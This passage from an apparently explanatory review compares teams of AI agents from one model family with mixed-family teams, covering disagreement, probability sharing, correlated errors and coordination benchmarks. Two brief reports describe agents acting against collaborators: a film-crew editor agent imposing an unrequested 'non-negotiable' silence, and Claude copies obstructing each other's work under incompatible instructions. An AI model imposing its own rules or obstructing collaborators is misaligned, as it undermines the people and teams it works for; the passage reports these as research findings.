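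Pairs of identical agents also had 40% lower odds of any disagreement than mixed pairs, after the researchers controlled for model strength. When identical agents did disagree, they disagreed about the same sorts of things as mixed pairs.

Disagreement can help a team by exposing a mistake. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move by Grok 3 mini. Grok went back over what each of them could see, and Gemini accepted the move. Grok 3 mini challenges its partners, which may be why it did nearly as well in mixed pairs as with a copy of itself.

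A much less controlled experiment also found more disagreement in a mixed group. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the fifth mixed them. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports that the Claude town approved 98% of the proposals put to a vote, while the mixed town had the most disagreement and debate. The company ran each town only once and gave the agents no shared task, so the results suggest that agents can behave differently in mixed groups but don't show whether they work together better or worse.

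### Sharing how sure an agent is

Agents with different information can also fail because they share too little of it. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied whether two agents do better if they tell each other how likely each option is to be right, instead of naming only the option they prefer. They used the same kind of maze and a simple mathematical game that shows how the difference arises.

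In a three-round version of the game, there are three hidden numbers, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. They must choose between two actions, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

p = 0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

If b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, then p = 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 2 is the better choice.

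If the agents only name actions, they get this wrong. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her. She estimates 0.70 and says "action 1". Bob can now work out that b₁ is +1. He estimates 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55, so he also says "action 1". But he would have said this whatever b₂ was, so Alice learns nothing from him and repeats her choice.

If Alice and Bob share probabilities, Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.55. Alice knows that Bob would have said 0.85 if b₂ had been +1, so b₂ must be −1. She combines this with what she knows about b₃, gets 0.45 and switches to action 2. Agents that only name actions choose the wrong one in a quarter of cases in this version of the game.

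Language models gained less from this than the mathematics predicts. When Shi and colleagues asked models to state probabilities in the maze, pairs often did no better than when they only proposed moves, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. Pairs consistently improved when the researchers corrected the numbers to match how often such statements had turned out to be true. This correction might be especially useful in mixed teams if "90% sure" means something different from one family to another, but the study doesn't establish that it does.

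Village agents usually post plain claims, such as that a form is live, without saying how sure they are. This gives teammates little basis for weighing one agent's claim against another's.

### Fewer shared mistakes

The main argument for mixing families is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every agent gives the same wrong answer, a vote among them is no better than asking one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how much this matters by estimating how many independent agents a team is worth:

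N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between them. A team with N = 30 is equivalent to 30 independent agents when ρ is 0, but to only one agent when ρ is 1.

In one study, teams of up to 30 agents debated questions, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, the correlation between agents was 0.886 in teams that used one model, so 30 agents were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.886), or about 1.12 independent agents. In teams that mixed the three families, the correlation fell to 0.735, and 30 agents were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the equivalent number of independent agents rose from 1.79 to 2.25.

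*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also reports that two agents from the same family agreed more often than two from different families, so shared family seems to be one source of the overlap. But even a mixed team of 30 was equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. An agent can also lower the correlation by making mistakes the others don't make, so greater independence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

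*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether mixing gives better answers. The researchers compared single models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, teams that used only one developer's models, and a team that combined all three. On the hardest of four accuracy measures, the mixed team was right in 23.0% of cases, compared with 21.4% for Google's model working alone and 20.2% for the best single-family team, which was also Google's. The mixed team led on the other three measures by smaller amounts.

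The results were less clear on a second set of cases. The mixed team scored highest on the hardest measure, with 48.3% against 47.1% for the next best, but OpenAI's model working alone beat it on two of the other three measures. The mixed team corrected some of the OpenAI team's mistakes, but it also made new ones when the Gemini and Claude agents outvoted an OpenAI agent that had the right diagnosis. In one dataset, the corrections and new mistakes cancelled out exactly.

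Choosing teammates more carefully might reduce this problem. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) scores candidate models on quality and on how much their errors and answers differ, then builds a small team from those scores. These teams consistently beat teams chosen on quality alone. Picking models from different developers is therefore only a rough way to find ones that complement each other, since two models from different families may share more mistakes than two from the same family.

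### A cost in coordination

Those studies mostly asked agents to answer questions, where a team can benefit from a better answer even if its members work together badly. Village agents also have to hand over files, keep to agreed roles and act in the right order.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) scores coordination separately from tasks that don't require it, in a game for teams of three. The researchers tested six mixed teams, five of which crossed families. They compared each team with a baseline, the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below their baselines on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but they typically scored higher on the other tasks. Five of the six finished within 0.8 points of their baseline overall.

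The researchers suggest that models from different families may have to reconcile different ways of communicating and planning. Roles also mattered, as one team improved when a Gemini model took over as the miner, though its score of 8.6 was still below its baseline of 11.9. Most teams played only ten games, so these results are early. They are still more relevant to the Village than the question-answering studies, and they suggest that mixing families can help with individual tasks while making teamwork slightly harder.

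### Do copies of one model specialise?

Many of the Village's habits that might seem to come from mixing rival models, such as specialisation, also arise in experiments with identical agents.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups in which every agent ran on the same model, mainly groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see each other's guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

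If all ten agents react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. They need to settle into different roles, with some making large changes and others small ones. Riedl found that giving each agent its own personality produced stable differences between them. These differences became useful for reaching the target when the prompt also told the agents to think about what the others might do. Riedl doesn't claim these groups do better than a single agent, and in preliminary tests each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

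In a more practical task, Anthropic gave 45 agents running on one Claude model a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21.

This comparison greatly overstates the benefit of working together. The group used about four times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process, as the separate agents did. It could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay in each program's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside that code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods found about the same number per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both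 would have found more than either alone.

The film crews that Google Cloud ran for an internal competition also divided work in ways nobody had planned. *What 10 autonomous film crews taught us about agent teamwork* (Holmes and Chinoy, 2026) describes ten crews, each with one agent to write the script, one to operate the image and video tools and one to edit. On one crew, the editor built an eight-second silence around a line in the script and marked it as non-negotiable, though the writer hadn't asked for it. When another crew's editor crashed, its technical lead read the editor's plan and finished the film.

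The crews are a weaker baseline than Anthropic's agents because Google had assigned the main roles and the project used combinations of different models. Their results still suggest that written plans help whichever models are on the team. Crews recovered from crashes when they kept their decisions in shared files, but lost decisions kept only in messages when an agent restarted.

### Duplication and conflict without mixing

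Identical agents can duplicate one another's work even more closely than Village agents do. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a Claude model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code and gave it the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

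Anthropic expects agents with different histories, or from different developers, to vary more. But the mixed Village team also duplicated work, such as by making several sign-up forms for the same event. Mixing families may make two agents less likely to have the same idea, but each agent still needs a way to know when a teammate has already started a job. To avoid duplication, Google's crews pitched their ideas to one another before filming, so that a crew could switch if others had chosen the same subject.

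Anthropic's game-building groups, of ten to 80 agents, also show that agents can avoid duplication and conflict without working together. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of code changes but completed very few of them, often because they clashed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by keeping each agent almost entirely within its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All of these models belong to one family, so groups can differ greatly even without mixing families.

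Anthropic also tried assigning roles and, in some groups, appointing one agent as chief executive to give the others their tasks. Neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every version. Leaders did help a great deal in the fishing groups in AgentElect, but those groups only had to agree on how much to catch.

Open conflict doesn't require rival families either, since copies of the same Claude model obstructed each other's work when Anthropic gave them incompatible instructions.
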